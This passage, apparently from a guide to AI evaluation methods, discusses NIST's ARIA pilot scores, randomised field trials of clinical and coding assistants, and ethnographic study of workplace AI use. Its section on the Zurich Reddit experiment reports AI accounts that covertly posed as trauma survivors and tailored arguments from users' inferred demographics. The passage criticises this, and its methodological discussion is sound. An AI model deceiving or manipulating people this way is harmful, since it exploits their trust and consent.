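NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column represents a different application doing a different task. Meal Planner's score of 6.30 and TV Spoilers' score of 4.29 therefore don't show that Meal Planner is riskier. Greenberg and colleagues add that the pilot scores don't yet account for uncertainty. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that NIST did not design ARIA for oversight or certification.

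Taking the maximum prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. This is sensible if Meal Planner gives unsafe advice about coeliac disease, since a group of 19 field testers may not include anyone who has it. But the result can then depend on the weakest evidence. Greenberg and colleagues say that Meal Planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples. Its top score, 6.30, includes no user's judgement and would have been the same even if everyone who tried the application had given it a perfect rating. A mean would have included people's experience, but would have given a handful of scripted prompts the same weight as all the field testers.

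The mathematics of the tree allows for a more cautious comparison. For two trees with the same structure and the same rules for combining scores, Greenberg and colleagues define

$$\mathcal{M}_i \leq \mathcal{M}_j \iff F_{i,k} \leq F_{j,k} \ \text{ for every node } k$$

where $F_{i,k}$ is the score of tree *i* at node *k*. Suppose a developer releases a new version of Meal Planner that does better in model testing but worse in field testing. Neither tree is then lower at every node, so neither version counts as less risky overall, and the developer has to decide which difference matters more. The top score alone would conceal that choice.

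### Why the levels disagreed

The risk score for the TV Spoilers application rose from 2.29 in model testing to 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing, but the high field score reflects testers' lukewarm opinions of the application rather than dangers that the scripted tests had missed. Field testers' answers on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each produced a risk score of 5.00, the middle of the scale. Their answers on whether the application had revealed spoilers produced a score of 0.00, the lowest possible, and their answers on accuracy produced 1.67.

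Annotators nevertheless scored guardrail violations in the same field dialogues at 3.26. The application may have withheld harmless information, which counts as a violation and would also explain why testers found it incomplete. Or testers may have read spoilers without recognising them. NIST had suggested asking about shows they had never seen, and people who don't know a plot can't always recognise a spoiler.

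The field score also depends on how the evaluators combined the field testers' five questionnaire items. They used the median, which was 5.00, rather than the mean, which was 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, below red teaming's 3.55, and given red teaming the top score. The set of items that annotators answered also varied between levels. On the five items that all three levels share, TV Spoilers averages 2.29 in model testing, 3.74 in red teaming and 2.88 in field testing. The script does seem to have understated the risk, but the evidence that ordinary use was riskier than deliberate attack is weak.

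Meal Planner's scores fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which are that users overlooked faults that annotators noticed, that the application handles single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts don't reflect how people plan meals. The first can't account for most of the gap, because the annotators also judged the field dialogues much more favourably, with their average on the five shared items falling from 6.30 to 2.84. The prompts are a likelier cause. Several open with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense unless the application has followed the conversation. Field testers may also have made easier requests, which an evaluator could check by giving their questions to the application as a script.

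The indicator for superfluous information needs checking before anyone relies on it. In field testing, annotators' scores for it were 7.41 for Pathfinder and 7.42 for each of the other two applications. The scores can't be used to rank the applications, but they show that the indicator barely varies between a travel planner and a recipe assistant. This casts doubt on what Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity, since the indicator may reflect the annotation procedure more than the application. Only two people annotated the indicator's category across the whole pilot, and they made 65 annotations in all.

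The disagreement between levels is still the pilot's most useful result because it shows the evaluator where to look next. A benchmark alone would have made TV Spoilers look fairly safe but wouldn't have shown that people found it unhelpful. It would also have flagged a problem with Meal Planner without indicating that the script might be at fault.

### What ARIA's levels leave out

ARIA's three testing levels cover only two of the three layers proposed by Weidinger and colleagues. Model testing and red teaming mainly examine capability, field testing examines interaction, and nothing in the pilot examines systemic impact. NIST asked red teamers how much effort an attack had taken, which would be evidence about interaction, but their answers didn't count toward the score. A session with a chatbot can't show whether a meal planner changes who cooks in a household, or whether thousands of families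 end up eating the same ten dishes. Weidinger and colleagues include a separate systemic layer because some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions and appear only at scale.

NIST also set all the criteria. It chose the scenarios and the questions for the questionnaire, and wrote the guardrails. Field testers could bring their own diets and favourite programmes, which made their requests more realistic than a script, but they couldn't add a standard of their own. They came closest in two text boxes, where they could explain how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal and whether they would use the application again. The tree didn't include those explanations, the ratings beside them or the questions about trust.

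ARIA's scores therefore have the same gap as Weerwi's logs. A tester who lives alone and one who shares a kitchen with her mother-in-law could give a dinner plan the same high marks, even if the mother-in-law has planned the family's meals for thirty years and will feel dismissed by a printed menu. An interviewer could ask the second tester about her household, but would first need a reason to think the mother-in-law mattered.

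A related difficulty arises when evaluators use stand-ins for serious risks, such as a leaked plot twist for a leaked diagnosis. In both cases, software has released something it should have withheld, so a spoiler may be an adequate and much safer way to test whether an application obeys an instruction to withhold information. But a diagnosis that reaches someone's employer can be a betrayal, depending on who was entitled to know. People's reactions to spoilers are therefore poor evidence of how they would react to a breach of confidence.

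The framework of Weidinger and colleagues is more open than ARIA on this point. They count qualitative studies as evaluations, recommend participatory methods for making harms measurable, and acknowledge that evaluation is never neutral. But their survey starts from six areas of harm, including misinformation and malicious use, taken from earlier research. A community could object to something outside all six, or could consider one of the listed harms a benefit. Evaluators who move from the capability layer to the systemic one observe more, but at every layer they can still judge the results by standards the community doesn't share.

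ARIA's common scenarios and fixed questions let other evaluators repeat the exercise, which they couldn't do with a month spent in one family's kitchen. This advantage will matter more as other organisations adopt the method. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. In the pilot, evaluators matched the questions to the construct of validity and reliability only after testing, but NIST intends to do this in future while it designs the questions. An organisation planning its own evaluation could invite affected people to take part at that stage, before anyone has decided what a good meal plan is.

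## Field trials that measure outcomes among real users

The most direct way to test a claimed benefit is a field trial, in which people use the system for their own work or problems.

### Choosing the unit, comparison, outcome and duration

Researchers have tested the same AI tool twice at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction early in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision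 support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a more formal trial that began that April.

An evaluator first decides what to assign at random, such as tasks, people, teams or whole sites. Assigning individual patients would give the most precise result at Penda, but an officer who learned something from a red alert would still know it when treating a later patient assigned to care without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assigned officers and kept each one in the same group throughout. Officers still talk to each other, and one told Korom and colleagues that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Assigning whole clinics would reduce this spillover, but Penda has only 16, and they serve different populations.

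Assigning officers costs precision because one officer's patients tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients needed grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. If ρ were 0.05, they would have needed more than five times as many patients as a trial that assigned patients individually.

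The comparison group should have whatever people would otherwise use. At Penda, the comparison officers used the same electronic record with the tool's alerts switched off. During the 2025 introduction, Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for these officers, logging the alerts they would have seen. These logs show how often officers leave a serious warning unresolved when they can't see it. One young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts that the officer couldn't see, so evaluators who log silent warnings should decide in advance who will monitor them and when that person must intervene.

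The evaluator should choose the outcome before the trial starts, and it should be one the system can't improve without helping people. Officers using AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters at the end of the study compared with 490 in the other group. A doctor who judges care by reading the notes may therefore mistake better record-keeping for better care. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after receiving medicines that a doctor judged inappropriate, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients didn't go elsewhere when they felt Penda had met their need for medicine. Treating fewer visits to other providers as a success would therefore reward inappropriate prescriptions, and an evaluator would need to know what a prescription means to patients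 to understand why.

A trial has to last long enough for people to learn to use the tool. In the first month at Penda, officers with access to the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than officers without it, a difference that chance could explain. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. Neither Penda study lasted long enough to show whether officers learn from the tool over a year or come to depend on it.

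Developers may also update a model during the trial. An evaluator can freeze the model and its instructions, which gives a clear answer about a system that may be out of date by publication. Or the evaluator can allow and log updates, and test the service as its developers maintain it. Updates don't bias the comparison if both groups run at the same time, but the result then averages over several versions. Penda changed the instructions and made the tool faster during the first month, so Korom and colleagues based their main results on the later weeks. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o as their model, although they began enrolling patients on 22 April. Either the date is wrong or officers started with a different version, and a dated log would show which.

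Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance, even in qualities nobody measured, such as how conscientious the officers are. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the evaluator can attribute the difference to the assignment. But randomisation doesn't show why a tool helped, whether it would help elsewhere or what people thought of it, and it can't correct for people who refuse to take part. To find explanations, someone has to watch people work, as Penda's staff did when they shadowed officers at every clinic and discovered that slow software was delaying the alerts.

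### Medical chatbots and the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked nearly 1,300 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of the scenarios, one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and the other about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source.

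Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Participants who used a search engine identified the condition over 40% of the time. The chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

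Much of the gap came from the conversations. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the pain began. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

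According to StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), the researchers chose these models because they did so well with the full information, so the 95% isn't typical of all chatbots. This makes the comparison more informative, because a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the failures. But the participants were only playing patients, as in ARIA's field testing, so this was a randomised experiment and not strictly a field trial. Someone with a real headache knows how it started but may be too frightened to describe it well, so the figures for real patients could be higher or lower. The models were among the best in late 2024, and developers have since replaced them. A newer model that asks better questions might close the gap, but showing that would take another study with people.

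### AI Consult in Nairobi

Korom and colleagues analysed about 39,600 visits to 106 clinical officers in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the officers in each clinic access to the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The published figures imply that the panel found serious treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

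Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They didn't know which group each visit came from, so their disagreement probably made the effect look smaller than it was. A bigger problem is that Penda's managers ran a campaign at the same time, coaching the officers who had the tool and telling each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in this group and stayed at 40% in the other. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the campaign. Officers with the tool also spent a median of about three and a half minutes longer on each visit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

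The benefit to patients was less clear. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the researchers had no answer from about 60% of patients.

Agweyu and colleagues made patients' health the main outcome. They enrolled 9,691 patients, whom 103 officers treated between April and July 2025, and Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is

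$$\frac{102/4591}{94/4560} \approx 1.08$$

where a value above 1 means more failures with the tool. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers got 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The direction changes because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The clinic in Kawangware, for example, contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. If some clinics see sicker patients, the adjusted figure is fairer, but it is still compatible with no effect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) mentions a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds ratio but not the raw counts. In the article, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His team had planned for a much larger effect, a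 halving of failures from 2% to 1%.

The trial's results suggest that a large short-term benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Its physicians rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, which supports the earlier finding, this time without the management campaign. They also judged 918 of 1,000 red-alert responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to reason better. But officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of those 1,000 cases, and a better model may not increase that number.

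### Developers who believed they were faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, ran a trial in which the outcome was time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the change in time as

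$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. They defined the tasks before assigning them because AI can increase other common measures, such as lines of code, without getting more work done.

Becker and colleagues found that, across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. From a survey alone, the researchers would have concluded that the tools made developers faster.

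The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the tools' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have been a good reason to like a tool that slowed them down. The estimate is rough because it comes from 16 developers who reported their own times, and it may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had found that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a set task, also with a wide confidence interval.

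METR (2026) published results from a second experiment in February. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

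METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. Randomisation balanced the tasks that developers submitted, but METR couldn't measure the ones they withheld. Randomising developers rather than tasks would reduce this problem but would probably deter even more people from joining. A comparison group is supposed to represent ordinary practice, but some developers no longer ordinarily worked without AI.

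METR (2026) also ran a survey, published in May, in which the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects. Developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but nobody has a reliable estimate of by how much.

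### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes a member's mind, the member awards its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to measure how often the accounts could change people's views. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters.

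Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media reported that a separate AI inferred members' age, race, gender, location and politics from their posting histories to make the comments more persuasive. The forum bans undisclosed AI and automated accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers knew about the rules, and The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes their defence that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

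The deception also makes the result hard to interpret. A member who gave a delta to the supposed rape survivor may have been persuaded by a good argument or by false testimony, and the count is the same either way. Members of this forum give deltas to acknowledge that another person has argued honestly and well, so the researchers measured persuasion by a custom that relies on the trust they were breaking.

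Ho (2025) reported that the moderators found out about the experiment when the researchers contacted them in what the researchers called a "disclosure step". The moderators told the members, described the experiment as psychological manipulation and complained to the university. They asked it to prevent publication, discipline the researchers and apologise. According to Notebookcheck, they also accused the researchers of switching from the values-based arguments that the ethics commission had approved to personalised arguments that it had not approved. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews of future studies. Retraction Watch learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee.

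### Consent, disclosure and bystanders

The Zurich researchers had a real difficulty, because people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently, and someone using AI to manipulate a forum wouldn't announce it. But consent doesn't require telling people which group they are in. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, patients or their guardians gave written consent before the visit and learned that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it. The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators to host debates among volunteers who knew that some commenters might be AI, and told them afterwards which ones were. Wary volunteers might have been harder to persuade, and the finding would have been narrower.

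Researchers can also test persuasiveness without live users. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). This deceives nobody in the forum, but it can't show how a live conversation would develop.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks, even low ones. A lower-risk trial may not need each participant's consent to that specific study. Korom and colleagues relied on Penda's general consent form, which covered follow-up calls and the use of patients' data for research. An ethics committee accepted this because the study didn't change the care patients would otherwise have received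 during the rollout. The Reddit intervention, by contrast, existed only because of the experiment, and its risks included distressing members who confided in an invented survivor. The forum also had moderators who could have refused on its behalf. An evaluator who enters a community should ask permission from the people who look after its rules as well as from the individuals taking part.

Trials affect bystanders too. Thousands of people may have read the AI comments without replying. Even in METR's trial, other developers usually reviewed the code, so the trial affected people METR was not paying. Live tests of AI agents in 2026 reached people who had not agreed to take part.

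Before starting, an evaluator should list everyone the system could contact or affect, restrict its accounts and tools accordingly, and give outsiders a way to complain. Reddit learned of the Zurich experiment only after it was over, so it could not object while the experiment was running. Somebody independent should also be able to call for a halt. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a safety board reviewed the study after the first 1,000 patients, received reports of serious harm within 48 hours and could recommend stopping.

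## Conducting an ethnographic evaluation

In an ethnographic evaluation, a researcher spends weeks or months in a setting to find out how people fit an AI system into their day and what they think they are doing when they use it. The plan changes as the researcher learns more, but the researcher can explain the choices made at each step, and others can criticise them.

A study of a US technology company with about 200 employees illustrates most of the steps. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, conducted it between April and December 2025. According to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, the company offered all staff subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. The researchers reported initial findings in *Harvard Business Review* in early 2026 and concluded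 that AI had intensified work rather than reduced it. Ye described their methods in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

### Access and independence

The evaluator can come from inside or outside the organisation. Insiders hear the unwritten reasons for decisions. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent twelve weeks as a member of a team developing a language-model system, and could follow how developers and teaching experts decided what counted as good performance. An insider may also know about workarounds that colleagues would hide from a visitor. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an autoethnography (a study of the researcher's own experience), describes the unseen work of making generative AI usable in an organisation.

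But an insider works for an employer, which can give the people being observed a reason to hold back. Rheams (2024), a researcher at the software company Atlassian, planned to observe support engineers to help build an AI assistant for them. At the time, people saw AI as a threat to customer-service jobs, and Rheams was advising senior leaders. An engineer in that position has a good reason not to show how much of the job an assistant could do.

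Outside funding helps an evaluator stay independent, but doesn't guarantee it. Duke University's hospital built Sepsis Watch, a system that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that Duke paid for the system, while outside foundations paid for an anthropologist, Madeleine Clare Elish, to study its effects on the staff. Elish co-wrote the paper with people who built the system.

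Vendors can get access to companies that few academics could. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economics team conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which is not an especially flattering result for Anthropic. But a sample of current customers leaves out companies that tried Claude and stopped using it.

Critics object that ethnographers depend on the host's permission. A company with something to hide can refuse access, or admit the researcher but close the awkward meetings. A written agreement helps with closed meetings. It should let the researcher approach anyone willing to talk, including people who have left, and publish without the host's approval, except for factual corrections and confidential information. It should also keep fieldnotes away from managers. The researcher should record every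 refusal so that readers know where the account is weak. Hosts can still refuse outright, so published ethnographies probably over-represent organisations that are confident about their AI. Researchers can sometimes study the others through former staff, trade unions and patients' groups. They should worry if a manager chooses all the interviewees, or if people keep asking what the boss will hear.

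### Choosing sites and when to start

A typical site gives a better picture of ordinary use, but an evaluator can test a system harder at a site where it is likely to fail. To find out whether recruiters defer to the railway's ranking software, an evaluator could compare an office that has time to spare with one that is months behind. If recruiters in the overloaded office still read the low-ranked applications, there is much less reason to worry about deference. Evaluators can also use earlier failures to decide where to look. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used a pop-up alert that appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Anyone evaluating Sepsis Watch should visit the staff who had learned to dismiss the old alert.

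The approved system may not be the one people use most. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), 32 leaders at 27 organisations described staff who used public AI tools before their organisation provided its own and continued afterwards. Only one organisation reported no such use, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. The leaders mostly described other people's habits, though one admitted to preparing a technical report this way. Some of this use happens at home, where an observer in the office can't see it. A site is a poor choice if the vendor recommended it or if everyone there volunteered for the pilot, unless the evaluator also visits less willing sites.

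Evaluators who start before the system arrives can see which problems are older than the AI. Duke's clinicians, for instance, thought most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up rather than a failure to detect the condition, so the team designed most of the software to track treatment. Starting afterwards is cheaper and often the only option, but then the comparison relies on people's memories. Ye asked employees what had changed since AI arrived. Such answers should be treated with caution, because developers in the METR trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If long-serving staff say that a supposed effect of the AI has always been there, the evaluator has misjudged what things were like before the AI.

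The evaluator should also stay beyond the first few weeks. Sendak and colleagues found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time. A short visit at launch would have missed any later adjustment.

### Shadowing people and following a case

A researcher can shadow one person through the day or follow one case through the organisation. Shadowing is better for seeing interruptions, breaks and switches between tools. Following a case shows what happens when work passes from one person to another.

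At Duke, the model calculated a risk score for each patient every hour. Patients who scored above 60% appeared in red on a nurse's iPad, although only about one in five patients flagged at that threshold was a true case. The nurse phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat the patient. The nurse then tracked the treatment on the iPad. The doctor didn't see the app, so a researcher who shadowed only doctors would have seen little more than a phone call. A researcher who followed the alert would have found that nurses read the patient's full record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions, a step the designers hadn't planned.

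The amount of observation varies a lot between studies. According to El Observador's *Descubren un aumento “silencioso” de la carga laboral debido a la IA*, Ye was on site two days a week, which comes to roughly 70 days if she missed no weeks. She and Ranganathan also followed the company's internal communication channels. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how a technology organisation adopted responsible-AI practices, researchers observed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. The observation took about 22 hours over eight months and produced more than 50 pages of notes.

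People may behave differently when someone is watching. It is usually hard to keep up a performance for months while doing a job, so a researcher can compare the first weeks with later ones. The researcher can also check what they saw against messages and documents that people produced for other reasons, as long as the writers know the researcher is reading them, or ask a colleague whether a particular morning was typical. These checks work less well for practices that people hide from one another, since someone who conceals AI use from a manager may also conceal it from a researcher. If people are still giving the researcher demonstrations in the third month instead of working, the observation isn't working.

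### What to look for

Repair work is what people do, including workarounds, to keep an activity going when a system fails or doesn't fit. It is useful evidence because successful repairs hide the problem from anyone who looks only at results. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, found that Duke's nurses did most of the repair work around Sepsis Watch. They had to tell doctors, who ranked above them, that a patient might have sepsis, and say it in a way the doctors would accept. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes the nurses as repairing social norms and expectations rather than physical breakages.

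Similar work occurs in very different settings. *Patchwork*, a study of two US waste-handling sites, describes workers who continually calibrated and repaired AI systems to make up for the difference between what the technology was supposed to do and what it did. Such work can be necessary even without the system malfunctioning. In *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026), an automated ride-pooling service made operationally valid decisions that clashed with passengers' expectations, and frontline workers had to deal with the consequences. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes a case in which the AI system, rather than a worker, wrote the procedure for managing its own limitation.

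Repair work shows that a system needs help to fit its setting, but it doesn't show that the system is bad, because people adapt to almost any tool. Sendak and colleagues treat the nurses' extra reading as a practice that helped Duke integrate the tool. Elish and Watkins emphasise that organisations often hide and undervalue such work. Elish co-wrote both accounts, which are compatible. To judge how serious the misfit is, an evaluator could check whether staffing plans allow time for nurses to read records, and what happens on nights when they are too busy to do so.

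Counting unused features doesn't show why people don't use them. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues note in *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor* that researchers have spent decades developing decision-support tools that clinicians then ignore. A clinician may ignore a tool because it is wrong, because it interrupts a conversation with a patient, or because nobody explained it. To find out which, the researcher has to be there when a clinician closes the tool and ask why.

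The evaluator should also record changes in who does what. Moody College of Communication at the University of Texas describes women at a recycling plant who monitored the robots while doing their own jobs, and reported problems to supervisors and the repair team. They were proud of this work, though the researchers thought they got too little recognition for it. The evaluator should therefore record how workers feel about the extra work as well as the burden it adds. Husler, in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*, reports a similar pattern in offices. That finding comes from two workshops, so the evaluator should follow it up by observation.

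Jokes and complaints can reveal a norm that nobody would state in an interview. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) takes its title from a worker's joke about generative AI. The joke makes sense only if people think less of work when they can tell that AI helped with it. A researcher who hears such a joke should note who laughs, then find out what happens to people whose AI use is noticed. If someone complains that an AI-written email is rude, the researcher can ask what standard they are applying to emails.

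### Writing fieldnotes

Writing notes in front of people preserves their exact words but reminds them that someone is watching. Writing afterwards is more discreet but loses detail. Most researchers compromise by jotting down a few words on the spot and writing a full account the same day. The following two invented notes describe the same five minutes in a housing office where AI drafts replies to tenants.

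> **Thin note (invented).** At 10:42, R. opens the AI's draft reply to a complaint about damp. She deletes the first sentence and types another. She reads something aloud to M. and both laugh. She sends the reply at 10:47.

> **Thick note (invented).** 10:42. R. opens the AI draft of a reply to Mrs K.'s third complaint about damp. It begins "We apologise for any inconvenience." R. deletes this and types "I know you've had to move the cot again." She reads the deleted sentence to M. in the voice they use for the head of department, and both laugh. M. says "inconvenience" is what you write when you aren't going to send anyone. R. tells me later that she always changes the opening so that tenants know a person has read their letter. She doesn't think of this as correcting the AI, because there was "nothing wrong with it". *My guess: in this office, a stock apology means that no repair is coming.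 To check: does M. change the opening too? Do tenants read it the same way?*

The thin note is accurate, and a software log would add little except the wording. From either, an evaluator might conclude that R. had accepted the draft after a small edit. The thick note explains what the sentence would have meant to people in the office and why a draft with no errors still needed repair. That interpretation could be wrong, so the researcher labels it as a guess and writes down how to check it. If a researcher writes that someone was "frustrated" without recording anything the person said or did, nobody can check the interpretation later.

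### Interviewing

Interviews reveal reasons and memories that observation can't. Asking everyone the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, while letting each person steer the conversation is more likely to turn up something new. Many researchers use semi-structured interviews, which have a list of topics but no fixed wording. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* began its interviews by asking about people's jobs, what they understood by "generative AI" and how they used it. Without asking what people understood by the term, an interviewer might record opinions about a different kind of software.

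People are less likely to repeat the company's official view of AI when they are asked about a particular piece of work, such as last Tuesday's report. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked people for a recent concrete task, a question inspired by the Critical Incident Technique, a method from the 1950s. The study relies on what people reported and doesn't claim to have observed their behaviour. A researcher who has also been on site can ask about something that both they and the interviewee saw.

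Ye conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations at the company. She asked them to walk her through their workflows, and they discussed what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. If every answer sounds like a company announcement, or if the interviewer was the first to use the key word in a finding, the evaluator needs to change the questions.

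### Coding, and how the Berkeley researchers reached their finding

A researcher codes the material by labeling passages in the notes and interviews and comparing those that share a label. Labels based on the claim under test, such as "overrules the ranking", make it easier to compare sites and answer the original question. Labels that come from the material can capture things nobody thought to ask about. Sendak and colleagues used grounded theory, which builds categories from the material. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by coding some of the notes without preset labels, defining the labels that prove useful, and applying those definitions to the rest. A label such as "trust" is too broad if it fits half the passages.

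The research question may change during the study. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* set out to improve an organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that the bigger problem was that practitioners resisted engaging with them at all. An evaluator who had coded only for the quality of the checklists would have missed this resistance.

Ranganathan and Ye began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. As Ye watched and talked to people, she noticed a pattern in their effort that didn't match what most people were saying about AI. The researchers eventually identified three ways work had intensified.

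- **More kinds of task:** Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Engineers then spent more time checking and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work, often in Slack threads or brief conversations at someone's desk.
- **Fewer breaks:** People sent prompts at lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could keep working while they were away.
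- **More tasks at once:** Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, or ran several AI agents at the same time.

The prompts employees sent at lunch show why the researchers needed more than usage data. According to El Observador, employees rarely thought of these prompts as extra work, partly because typing a line to an AI system felt more like chatting than working. Some realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

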